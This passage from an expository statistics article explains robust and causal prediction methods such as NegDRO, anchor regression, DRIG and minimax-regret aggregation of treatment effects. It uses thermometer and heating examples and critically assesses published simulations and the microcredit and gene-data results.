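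The two thermometers do not meet the condition, since the variance of the heating output never changes. Each predictor $(a,0)$ has the same risk with both thermometers, $(1-a)^2+1$. NegDRO still finds $(1,0)$ in the limit because it selects the predictor with the smallest risk among these. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that interventions on the covariates that the response directly affects can be enough if there are no hidden common causes and these interventions are uncorrelated with any interventions on the other covariates.

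The assumption about hidden causes matters. In the earlier example where sunshine influences both the heating and the temperature, NegDRO tends to (1.5, 0).

### Why gradient descent can find the solution

Negative weights generally make the objective non-convex, so a gradient method might stop at a poor solution. Dividing the objective by $1+gK$ helps show why this does not happen under the stronger identification condition. The result is the gap between the largest and the average risk, plus the average risk divided by $1+gK$.

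By the formula for $R_k(\gamma+u)$, the gap has only quadratic terms in $u$, so doubling $u$ quadruples the gap. The identification condition ensures that the gap is at least $\lambda\|u\|^2$ for some positive $\lambda$. The gap therefore increases along every straight line away from the causal coefficients, although at a fixed distance it may vary with direction.

The average risk can pull the solution away, but only weakly when $g$ is large. Moving outwards from $\gamma$ along $u$, the gap rises at a rate of at least $2\lambda\|u\|^2$, and the average risk falls at a rate of at most $2\|c\|\|u\|$. At a stationary point, where the objective has no slope in any direction, the two effects must balance. Every stationary point $\beta$ therefore satisfies

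$$\|\beta-\gamma\|\le\frac{\|c\|}{\lambda(1+gK)}.$$

Wang and colleagues describe the stationary points as globally optimal. This is exactly true in the limit of infinite $g$, where the causal vector is the only stationary point. For finite $g$, their theorem shows that all stationary points lie close to the causal coefficients, which is enough for gradient descent to work.

The squared gap also makes the estimates converge slowly. Sampling errors in the risks shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest subpopulation, and an error of this size can lead to a coefficient error of order $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the coefficient error therefore takes about 16 times as much data, and simulations by Wang and colleagues showed the same rate. When only some covariates receive interventions, their bound shrinks like $n^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as much.

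### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues introduced, protects against shifts in the mean up to a chosen strength. It uses anchors, observed variables that influence the system but are not influenced by it. Subpopulation labels can serve as anchors.

Let $r=Y-X^\top\beta$ be the prediction error and $P_Ar$ the part of it that a linear regression on the anchors predicts. The method minimises

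$$E\big[(r-P_Ar)^2\big]+s\,E\big[(P_Ar)^2\big],$$

where the analyst chooses the strength $s\ge0$. If the anchors are labels, $P_Ar$ is the average error in each subpopulation. The covariates must therefore be centred over all the data together, since centring them within each subpopulation would remove the shifts.

With $s=1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary average squared error, so the solution is pooled least squares. With $s=0$, the fit uses only variation within subpopulations. As $s$ grows, the solution approaches two-stage least squares, which predicts each covariate from the anchors and then regresses the response on these predictions. This method recovers the causal coefficients despite hidden common causes if the anchors affect the response only through the covariates and shift the covariates in enough independent directions.

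Anchor regression gives $b=1/3$ for the thermometers with $v=1$ and $v=3$, whatever the value of $s$. These thermometers differ in precision but not in average reading, so the labels do not predict the error.

Now suppose instead that both thermometers have $v=1$, but one reads one degree too high and the other one degree too low. For coefficients $(1-b,b)$ and equal shares, the loss is

$$(1-b)^2+b^2(1+s),\qquad\text{with its minimum at}\qquad b=\frac1{2+s}.$$

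The loss equals the risk for a thermometer that is wrong by $\sqrt s$ degrees. Anchor regression therefore minimises the worst-case risk over all thermometers that are wrong by at most this much. With $s=9$, which covers errors of up to three degrees, $b$ is 1/11. The risk at an error of three degrees is 0.91, compared with 1.56 for pooled least squares and 1 for the causal predictor. With no bias, the risk is 0.83, compared with 0.56 for pooled least squares.

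The general guarantee has the same form. When the observed subpopulations differ only in their means, the loss is the largest risk over all new shifts whose second-moment matrix is at most $s$ times that of the observed shifts. A new shift can be stronger than any in the data, but it must lie in the directions in which the observed means differ. The guarantee holds even if the causal coefficients are not identifiable, and even if the anchors act on the response or on hidden variables.

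### Using shifts in variance as well

Shen and colleagues developed DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), which also learns from differences in variance. It compares every subpopulation with a reference one, numbered 0, and minimises

$$R_0(\beta)+s\sum_kw_k\big[R_k(\beta)-R_0(\beta)\big],$$

where the weights $w_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. With $s=0$ this is least squares in the reference subpopulation, and with $s=1$ it is pooled least squares. If only the means differ, the loss is the same as in anchor regression.

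Of the thermometers with $v=1$ and $v=3$, the more precise one is the reference. With equal weights, DRIG gives $b=1/(2+s)$ and minimises the worst-case risk over all thermometers with $v$ up to $1+s$. Here DRIG is the same as NegDRO when $s=2+2g$, because both extrapolate from the same difference between two risks.

DRIG assumes that the reference subpopulation has the weakest interventions in every direction. An analyst can check this by comparing the joint second-moment matrices of the covariates and response. Shen and colleagues also give a weaker condition. If interventions act on the response or on hidden variables, the robustness guarantee still holds, but a large $s$ no longer leads to the causal coefficients.

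Suppose, for example, that open windows also raise the variance of the noise in the temperature from 1 to 2 in the second subpopulation. DRIG then gives

$$b=\frac{1+s/2}{2+3s/2},$$

which tends to 1/3 instead of zero. This is the right response to the observed pattern, because a stronger shift of the same kind makes the temperature harder to predict from the heating alone.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on gene activity in human cells, predicting one gene from nine others. The training data contained 11,485 untreated cells and ten groups of 100 to 500 cells, one group for an intervention on each of the ten genes. The test groups had interventions on other genes. The largest test error fell as $s$ increased and levelled off at about $s=5$. Anchor regression generally had a larger worst-case error, and group DRO did worse than both.

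The comparison with least squares is less informative than it looks, because Shen and colleagues selected the 50 test groups, out of hundreds possible, in which least squares fitted to untreated cells did worst. This selection favours any method that departs from least squares, though it gives DRIG no obvious advantage over anchor regression.

In another test, they predicted the heart rates of intensive-care patients from 31 covariates, using 784 patients from four US regions for training and 67 from a Boston hospital for testing. DRIG had a lower error than pooled least squares, but anchor regression and group DRO did not. DRIG's assumption about the reference subpopulation did not hold in these data, so the method can help even when that assumption fails, but 67 patients from one hospital are limited evidence.

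Choosing $s$ remains difficult without data from the target population. If target covariates are available, perhaps with a few responses, Shen and colleagues choose $s$ and the weights so that the second moments in the DRIG loss match those of the target as closely as possible.

### How the methods compare in simulations

Wang and colleagues compared NegDRO with several of these methods on simulated data from four subpopulations, each with 5,000 observations. The number of covariates ranged from 5 to 120. Two of them caused the response, and only the first five received interventions.

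Invariant causal prediction exceeded the 30-minute time limit at 20 covariates. Environment invariant linear least squares, which also searches through sets of covariates, was the most accurate method with up to 20 covariates but exceeded the limit at 25. NegDRO's estimates stayed close to the causal coefficients throughout. DRIG did well with five covariates and failed with more, even though Wang and colleagues chose its strength parameter using the true coefficients.

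The paper attributes DRIG's failure to the covariates without interventions, which violate its assumptions. But a simpler simulation in the paper suggests that sampling error is the more direct cause. It has four covariates and two subpopulations of 10,000 observations, and the only intervention is on a covariate that the response affects. DRIG's estimates moved away from the causal coefficients as its strength parameter grew. With unlimited data they would approach them, because the penalty would remove that covariate from the predictor and least squares would find the remaining coefficients.

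In a finite sample, the Gram matrices also differ by chance in directions without interventions, and DRIG multiplies these differences by $s$. If the reference subpopulation has the larger sample variance in some direction, minimising the loss favours coefficients that exploit this difference. NegDRO avoids this particular weakness because it penalises the gap between the largest and the average risk, which cannot be negative.

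All the NegDRO simulations satisfied the assumption of additive interventions. They show that the method is fast and accurate when its model is right, but not how often it would find causes in real data.

### Nonlinear relationships

Extrapolating from observed shifts is harder when relationships are nonlinear. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, assume that an unknown transformation turns the covariates into a smaller set of features, and that these features and the response follow a linear causal model. They learn the features with a neural network and then apply DRIG to them.

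The network can recover the true features only up to an affine transformation, so it may mix, rescale and shift them. A linear regression on the transformed features can still make the same predictions as one on the originals. The resulting predictor has the smallest worst-case risk of any function, linear or not, if the noise and interventions have elliptical distributions, such as the normal, and the average intervention affects the response only through the features. This guarantee also assumes that the network has learned the features correctly.

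In simulations with two features and ten observed covariates, the method had lower errors than a standard neural network and one trained by invariant risk minimisation, which aims to protect against arbitrarily strong shifts. It still did well when the test data were not elliptically distributed.

Sola and colleagues also tested their method on the gene data used by Shen and colleagues, where it generally outperformed both networks, especially with a larger strength parameter. They did not compare it with linear DRIG, so the results do not show how much the nonlinear features contributed. How many features to use was also unclear in these data, and they recommended three or four.

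### Shifts in directions never observed

Anchor regression and DRIG can protect against stronger versions of the shifts in the training data, but new shifts may also go in other directions. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study how well any linear predictor can do in that case. They take the worst case over both the shifts and the causal models that fit the training data, because models that fit equally well may imply different risks after a new kind of shift.

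Suppose we have no thermometer, and the distribution of the heating output never changed in the training data. Least squares gives the heating a coefficient of 1. The causal coefficient $\theta$ could also be 1, or it could be 2 if people tend to turn up the heating when it is cold outside. We cannot distinguish these cases from the data, so we assume only that $\theta$ lies between $-C$ and $C$.

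Now let someone shift the heating at random, independently of everything else, with a mean squared shift of up to $q$. A predictor with coefficient $a$ has a worst-case risk of

$$1+(1-a)^2+q\,(C+|a|)^2.$$

For $C=2$ and $q=1$, this is 10 for the least-squares predictor and 6 for $a=0$. The best coefficient is $(1-2q)/(1+q)$ for $q$ below 1/2 and zero for larger shifts. If the heating may change a lot and we don't even know the sign of its effect, it is safest not to use the heating as a predictor.

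Kostin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Interventions in the training data identify the causal coefficients only in the directions of the observed shifts. Let $C_0$ be the greatest possible length of the unidentified part. Once shifts in new directions are large enough, the smallest worst-case risk is

$$q\,C_0^2+\text{the smallest robust risk of a predictor that ignores the new directions}.$$

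The robust risk in the second term is the worst-case risk over shifts in the observed directions. The first term grows with $q$ for every linear predictor, so no method can remove it. The worst-case risk of anchor regression and pooled least squares usually grows faster because they still use the new directions. Anchor regression approaches the optimum only as the new shifts become very small.

The advice to ignore these directions depends on the limit being symmetric around zero. If we knew the causal effect of the heating was between 0.5 and 1.5, a new shift would add at most $0.25q$ to the risk for $a=1$ but up to $2.25q$ for $a=0$. So even rough outside knowledge about the sign or size of an effect can change which predictor is safest.

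Kostin and colleagues also tested their predictor on gene data, predicting each of 28 genes from three others. They trained on untreated cells and on cells with an intervention on one of the three. Anchor regression and DRIG did best when the test cells had the same intervention, but both did worse than ordinary least squares when some test cells had an intervention on a different covariate. The new predictor then did better than all three, and its advantage grew with the share of unseen interventions. An analyst who uses anchor regression or DRIG should therefore ask whether new shifts will resemble the old ones, since a larger $s$ does not protect against shifts in new directions.

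### Why invariance cannot be learned without labels

All these methods require labels showing which subpopulation each observation came from. Without labels, causal models with different coefficients can fit the same pooled data, as a variation on the thermometer example shows.

Suppose the data come from many rooms, and each room's thermometer has a constant bias of its own. The biases are normal with variance 1, and each reading also contains a normal error of variance 1. In the pooled data, the total error therefore has variance 2. If the heating output and the noise in the temperature are also normal, pooled least squares gives

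$$Y=\tfrac23X_1+\tfrac13X_2+\text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance 2/3 and is independent of both covariates.

$X_2$ could instead be the output of a second heater. Let it equal $X_1$ plus an independent normal variable with variance 3, and let the equation above describe how the two heaters warm the room. The pooled distribution of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$ is the same as with the thermometers, but the causal coefficients are now (2/3, 1/3) instead of (1, 0).

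Even an infinite amount of unlabelled data is not enough to distinguish the two cases. Under unlimited interventions on $X_2$, a finite worst-case risk requires $b=0$ if $X_2$ is a thermometer and $b=1/3$ if it is a heater. Every linear predictor therefore has an infinite worst-case risk in at least one case.

Dividing the data into artificial groups does not solve this. If we separate observations with a small difference between $X_2$ and $Y$ from those with a large one, the coefficients (1, 0) have the same risk in both groups and appear to be causal. If we instead separate small values of $X_2$ from large ones, (2/3, 1/3) has the same risk in both groups. The data are the same in both cases, so which coefficients appear causal depends on how we divide them.

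Another recorded variable, such as the manufacturer of the device behind $X_2$, can help if it meets two conditions. First, given the true causes, the response must have the same distribution for every value of the variable. Second, the variable must change how the response relates to the covariates that are not causes, since otherwise the groups it defines would not differ in a useful way.

The manufacturer would meet both conditions if $X_2$ is a thermometer and some brands are less precise than others. In that case, (1, 0) would have the same risk for every brand. If $X_2$ is a heater and some brands are more powerful, (2/3, 1/3) would have the same risk for every brand instead. The floor of the building would be a poor grouping variable if upper floors are warmer with the same heating, because the response would differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the covariates.

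Time can play the same role, which is one reason to prefer blocks of consecutive observations to random groups. But the analyst cannot confirm the first condition from the data alone, because it refers to the causes they are trying to find. Someone has to know enough about how the data arose to judge whether the variable could affect the response in some other way.

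## Combining treatment effects from several sites

Sometimes the effects to be combined are already causal, because each subpopulation, or site, has run an experiment or measured its confounders, the variables that influence both who gets a treatment and how they fare. The worst case then only determines how to combine these effects, whereas a worst case over strong interventions can lead to the causal coefficients themselves.

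Let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be a person's outcomes with and without the treatment. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average difference the treatment makes among people with covariates $x$:

$$\tau_k(x)=E_k[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x].$$

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that effects estimated in one population rarely carry over unchanged to another.

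### Two sites with effects of 1 and 3

Suppose the treatment effect is 1 for everyone at one site and 3 for everyone at another. If we predict an effect of $t$ where the true effect is $\tau$, the improvement over predicting zero is $2t\tau-t^2$, and the regret is $(t-\tau)^2$.

The maximin effect is 1. It improves on predicting zero by 1 at the first site and by 5 at the second, but its regret at the second site is 4. The minimax-regret prediction is 2, which has a regret of 1 at both sites but does no better than predicting zero at the first.

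A charity that wants to promise donors only what every site supports would choose 1. A health service would choose 2 if it were planning its budget and overestimates and underestimates were equally costly.

The maximin effect is a cautious estimate of benefits but not of harms. If the effects at two sites were −1 and −3, the maximin effect would be −1, the smaller of the two harms. A regulator worried about side effects should therefore not use it as a safe estimate.

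### Predicting effects that nobody observes

Zhang, Huang and Imai (2026), in *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*, apply minimax regret to whole effect functions. They have covariates but no outcomes from a target population, and assume that the target's conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is a weighted average of the sites' CATEs, with the same unknown weights at every covariate value $x$.

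They treat the individual effect $D=Y(1)-Y(0)$ as the response. Nobody observes $D$, because each person either gets the treatment or does not. For a predictor $f$ and a target population $Q$, the risk is

$$E_Q\big[(D-f(X))^2\big]=E_Q\big[(\tau_Q(X)-f(X))^2\big]+E_Q\big[\operatorname{Var}_Q(D\mid X)\big].$$

Even a perfect experiment does not reveal the last term. Suppose that, among people with the same covariates, the outcome has variance 1 both with and without the treatment. The variance of the individual effect could be 0, if the treatment shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount, or as high as 4, if it reverses who does well and who does badly.

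Group DRO depends on this variance, so it cannot be used here without further assumptions. The variance cancels in both minimax regret and the maximin effect, so neither depends on it. For regret, only the squared error in predicting the CATE remains.

The solution is again the centre of the smallest ball containing all the sites, but each site is now represented by its CATE function instead of a coefficient vector. This centre is a weighted average of the site CATEs. The weights solve the same quadratic problem as in linear regression, except that the inner product of sites $k$ and $l$ is now the average of $\tau_k(X)\tau_l(X)$ over the target's covariates. The sites with effects 1 and 3 each get a weight of 1/2. Zhang and colleagues prove the result for any convex class of functions that contains the site CATEs, so each site can use whatever machine-learning method suits its data and share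 only the fitted function.

Their error bound for the estimate assumes that no site's CATE is a linear combination of the others, and it becomes very loose when one nearly is. The geometry gives another bound that doesn't need this assumption. If every site's function has a root-mean-square error of at most $\delta$ over the target's covariates, the combined function is within $2\sqrt{r\delta+\delta^2}$ of the true solution, where $r$ is the radius of the smallest ball. When the sites are similar, the weights are unstable, but $r$ is also small, which tightens this second bound.

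### The midpoint between the extreme sites

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the solution with CATEs of the form

$$\tau_k(x)=\beta_k\,x_1\mathbf 1(x_1>0)+x_1x_2.$$

The second term is the same everywhere. The first matters only when $x_1$ is positive, and its coefficient differs between sites. A predictor of the same form with coefficient $\beta$ has a regret at site $k$ of

$$(\beta-\beta_k)^2\,E\big[X_1^2\mathbf 1(X_1>0)\big].$$

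The expectation is over the target's covariates, so it is the same for every site. The largest regret therefore depends only on the $\beta_k$ farthest from $\beta$, and is smallest when $\beta$ is halfway between the lowest and highest $\beta_k$.

When three sites have coefficients of 1, 2 and 7, the minimax regret solution is 4, the midpoint of the smallest and largest coefficients. The middle site has no weight. The plain average is about 3.3. If the covariates are independent with mean zero, the maximin effect has a coefficient of 1.

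### Simulations and microcredit experiments

In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 people among ten sites and assigned the treatment at random. They compared minimax regret with the maximin effect and with a single model fitted to the pooled data. Over 1,000 repetitions, minimax regret had the lowest worst-case error, whether the CATEs all had the same form or had three different forms. The pooled model was sensitive to site size, for example when one site was ten times as large as the others. Minimax regret sometimes did worse at sites in the middle of the range, which is expected because it gives them little or no weight.

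The paper then used four experiments that offered poor households more access to credit and measured the effect on profits. The average estimated effects were \$0.18 in Mongolia, \$27 in Mexico, \$54 in Bosnia and \$104 in Morocco. Minimax regret put half its weight on Mongolia and half on Morocco, for an average effect of about \$52. The maximin effect put all its weight on Mongolia.

The first test used 12 mixtures of the four sites, each in different proportions. The table shows the squared error for three of these mixtures and the largest error over all 12. Two of the three took five eighths of their households from one country.

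| Target population | Pooled | Minimax regret | Maximin effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 296 | 35 | 2,026 |
| Mostly Mongolia | 1,102 | 687 | 497 |
| Mostly Morocco | 214 | 515 | 5,418 |
| Largest of the 12 | 1,102 | 687 | 5,418 |

Minimax regret had the lowest error for eight targets, pooling for three and the maximin effect for one. Pooling did well when the target resembled the pooled sample, in which Morocco was the largest site. The test favours all three methods, because it treats the estimated site effects as the true effects and every target is a mixture of the sites.

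In a second, harder test, Zhang and colleagues left out one country at a time and predicted its effects from the other three. They report a largest error of 1,806 for minimax regret, 2,278 for pooling and 5,194 for the maximin effect, though pooling did best in Mexico and Bosnia.

However, these results do not fit the site effects in the same paper. No estimated effect in the other three countries is below \$9.57, and none in Mongolia is above \$0.62. Any weighted average of the other countries' effects should therefore have a squared error of at least 80 in Mongolia, unless the fitted functions give very different values for Mongolian households, but the reported error for minimax regret is 44. Based on the average effects, minimax regret would predict about \$66 for Mongolia, with a squared error of about 4,300. The second test is therefore weak evidence until someone explains the discrepancy.

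### Choosing whom to treat

A doctor may need only a rule for deciding which patients to treat, rather than an accurate estimate of the treatment effect. In *Maximin-Projection Learning for Optimal Treatment Decision with Heterogeneous Individualized Treatment Effects*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2018) look for a single rule that works in every group of patients.

In their model, the CATE in group $k$ is $x^\top\beta_k+c_0$. The average effect $c_0$ is the same in all groups, and covariates are standardised within each group. They choose the unit vector $u$ that maximises the smallest inner product $u^\top\beta_k$ across groups, and treat patients for whom $x^\top u$ exceeds a threshold. If the covariates have a spherical distribution, such as independent standard normals, this rule maximises the smallest gain in average outcome across groups, compared with treating nobody.

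With standardised covariates, $u$ is the maximin effect $\beta^*$ rescaled to length 1. With the threshold that Shi and colleagues derive, the rule then treats a patient exactly when $x^\top\beta^*+c_0>0$. If $\beta^*$ is zero, the rule gives everyone the same treatment.

Suppose the effects in two groups have coefficients (1, 3) and (1, −1), as in the first running example, and $c_0=0$. The maximin rule treats patients whose first covariate is positive, and gains 0.40 in both groups. Using the minimax-regret coefficients (1, 1) instead gains 1.13 in the first group and nothing in the second. Minimax regret limits the error in the estimated effects, but does not guarantee that the resulting decisions benefit patients in every group.

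Shi and colleagues tested their rule on four simulated groups of 200 patients, leaving out one group at a time. In the simplest setting, it gained between 0.46 and 0.72 in the group left out, compared with 0.37 to 0.63 for a pooled rule. The design favoured their rule because the coefficient vectors formed two pairs, one at angles of 0° and 15° and the other at 70° and 90°, so leaving out a group always tilted the pooled rule towards the other pair. When the four vectors pointed in similar directions, the two rules performed about equally well.

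They also compared two drug strategies in 420 arthritis patients, grouped by when they joined an observational study. The maximin rule did much better than the pooled rule in the second group and slightly better in the other two. But its threshold for the second group was 2.38 standard deviations, so if the covariates are roughly normal, it would give the drug combination to fewer than 1% of patients. This suggests that giving the combination to fewer patients was better in that group, but it is little evidence of whether the rule selects the right patients.

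### Deciding whether to adopt a policy

A government may face the even simpler choice of whether to adopt a policy for a whole population. *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (Ishihara and Kitagawa, 2021) starts from published estimates $\hat\tau_k$ and their standard errors. Its rule is to adopt the policy if $\sum_kw_k\hat\tau_k\ge0$, where the effects are net of costs and the weights sum to one. The regret is the size of the true effect in the target population multiplied by the probability of a wrong decision.

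Let $s$ be the standard error of the weighted sum and $b$ its largest possible bias as an estimate of the target's effect. Under symmetry conditions on the possible effects, the largest regret is

$$s\,\eta(b/s),\qquad\eta(a)=\max_{t\ge0}\,t\,\Phi(a-t),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The best weights minimise this quantity.

Minimax regret penalises bias more than noise. Suppose one study has a standard error of 2 and its effect differs from the target's by at most 0.5, while another has a standard error of 0.5 and its effect differs by at most 2. The largest mean squared error is 4.25 for either study alone, but the largest regret is about 0.47 for the first and 1.26 for the second. Noise mostly causes mistakes when the true effect is small, so a wrong decision does little harm. A bias of 2 can reliably cause the wrong decision even when the true effect is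 well above zero.

Without sampling error, the minimax-regret choice is to adopt the policy if the midpoint of the possible net effects is at least zero. If the effect lies between 1 and 3 and the policy costs 1.5, the net effect is between −0.5 and 1.5, so the government adopts the policy. A government that wanted to avoid any risk of a net loss would reject it. Ishihara and Kitagawa add that, if the government may choose to treat only part of the population, Manski's earlier result gives the best share to treat. In this example the share is three quarters, which lowers the largest regret from 0.5 to 0.375.

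Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they allow the target's effect to lie outside the range of the studies' effects, but the analyst has to limit how much effects can differ between places, for example in proportion to differences in the places' characteristics. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) uses such a limit to decide both where to run an experiment and which places to treat afterwards. In its example from Bangladesh, an effect of 9.2 in the Dhaka–Gaibandha corridor would rule out a negative effect in the Dhaka–Pirojpur corridor, but not in more distant ones.

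### What the causal interpretation requires

The combined effect can be interpreted causally only if the site estimates can. Within each site, treated and untreated people with the same covariates must be comparable, and both groups must be present at every covariate value. Each site also needs people like those in the target population, or its fitted function has to extrapolate.

Suppose doctors at the site with an effect of 3 tend to treat healthier patients, which raises the estimate there to 5. The minimax-regret prediction then rises from 2 to 3, while the maximin effect stays at 1. If bias instead lowers the other site's estimate from 1 to 0, the maximin effect falls to 0 and the minimax-regret prediction falls to 1.5. Neither criterion can detect confounding, and either may give a confounded site a large weight because its estimate is extreme.

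The guarantees of Zhang and colleagues also require the target's CATE to be a weighted average of the site CATEs. If the true effect in a new population is 5, the prediction of 2 has a regret of 9, which exceeds the guaranteed maximum of 1. The condition can easily fail. In the microcredit data, the average effects in Mongolia and Morocco both lie outside the range of the other three countries.

Even when every site estimate is valid, the weighted average may not be the effect in any actual population. An effect of 2 would be the correct average for an equal mixture of people from the sites with effects 1 and 3, but would not be correct for any one of them. The treatment itself also varied across the microcredit experiments. The Bosnian study gave loans to applicants whom the lender would otherwise have narrowly rejected, while the Moroccan lender opened new branches. An average of those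 two effects does not describe what either programme would do anywhere.
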